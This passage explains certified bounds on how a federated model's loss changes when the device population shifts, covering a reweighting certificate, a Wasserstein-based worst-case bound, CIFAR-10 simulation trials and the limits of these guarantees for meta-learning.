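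If f(r) = (r − 1)², the certificate amounts to a ceiling on the shift gap of √ε times the standard deviation of the losses. This follows from the covariance formula, because a covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations. With ε set to the true distance, the ceiling equals the exact gap of 0.16 in the two-task example. Unlike the KL ceiling, it falls as a system's losses become more even across tasks.

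Reweighting can't account for kinds of device that the first network didn't contain. To cover these, Najafi and colleagues use a Wasserstein distance. They let an adversary alter each device's data by a limited amount, and they also limit the average alteration across devices. Each device calculates its worst loss for several amounts of alteration, and the server finds the division of the total among devices that produces the highest loss.

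In one trial, researchers built pairs of simulated networks from CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, with different mixtures of image resolution or colour. They trained a model on the first network and used the reweighting method to calculate an upper limit on the share of devices in the second whose loss would exceed any given value. The actual shares stayed within these limits and close to them. The Wasserstein limits also held in simulations that altered the images on each device.

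A certificate covers a shift only if the true distance is at most ε, and outside a simulation designers must justify their choice of ε with other evidence. The trials also used a model that doesn't adapt to each device. The reweighting argument should apply to meta-learning, since it needs only one loss per task, which designers can measure after adaptation. The Wasserstein version would need a new proof, because changing a task's data also changes the support set and therefore the adapted model.
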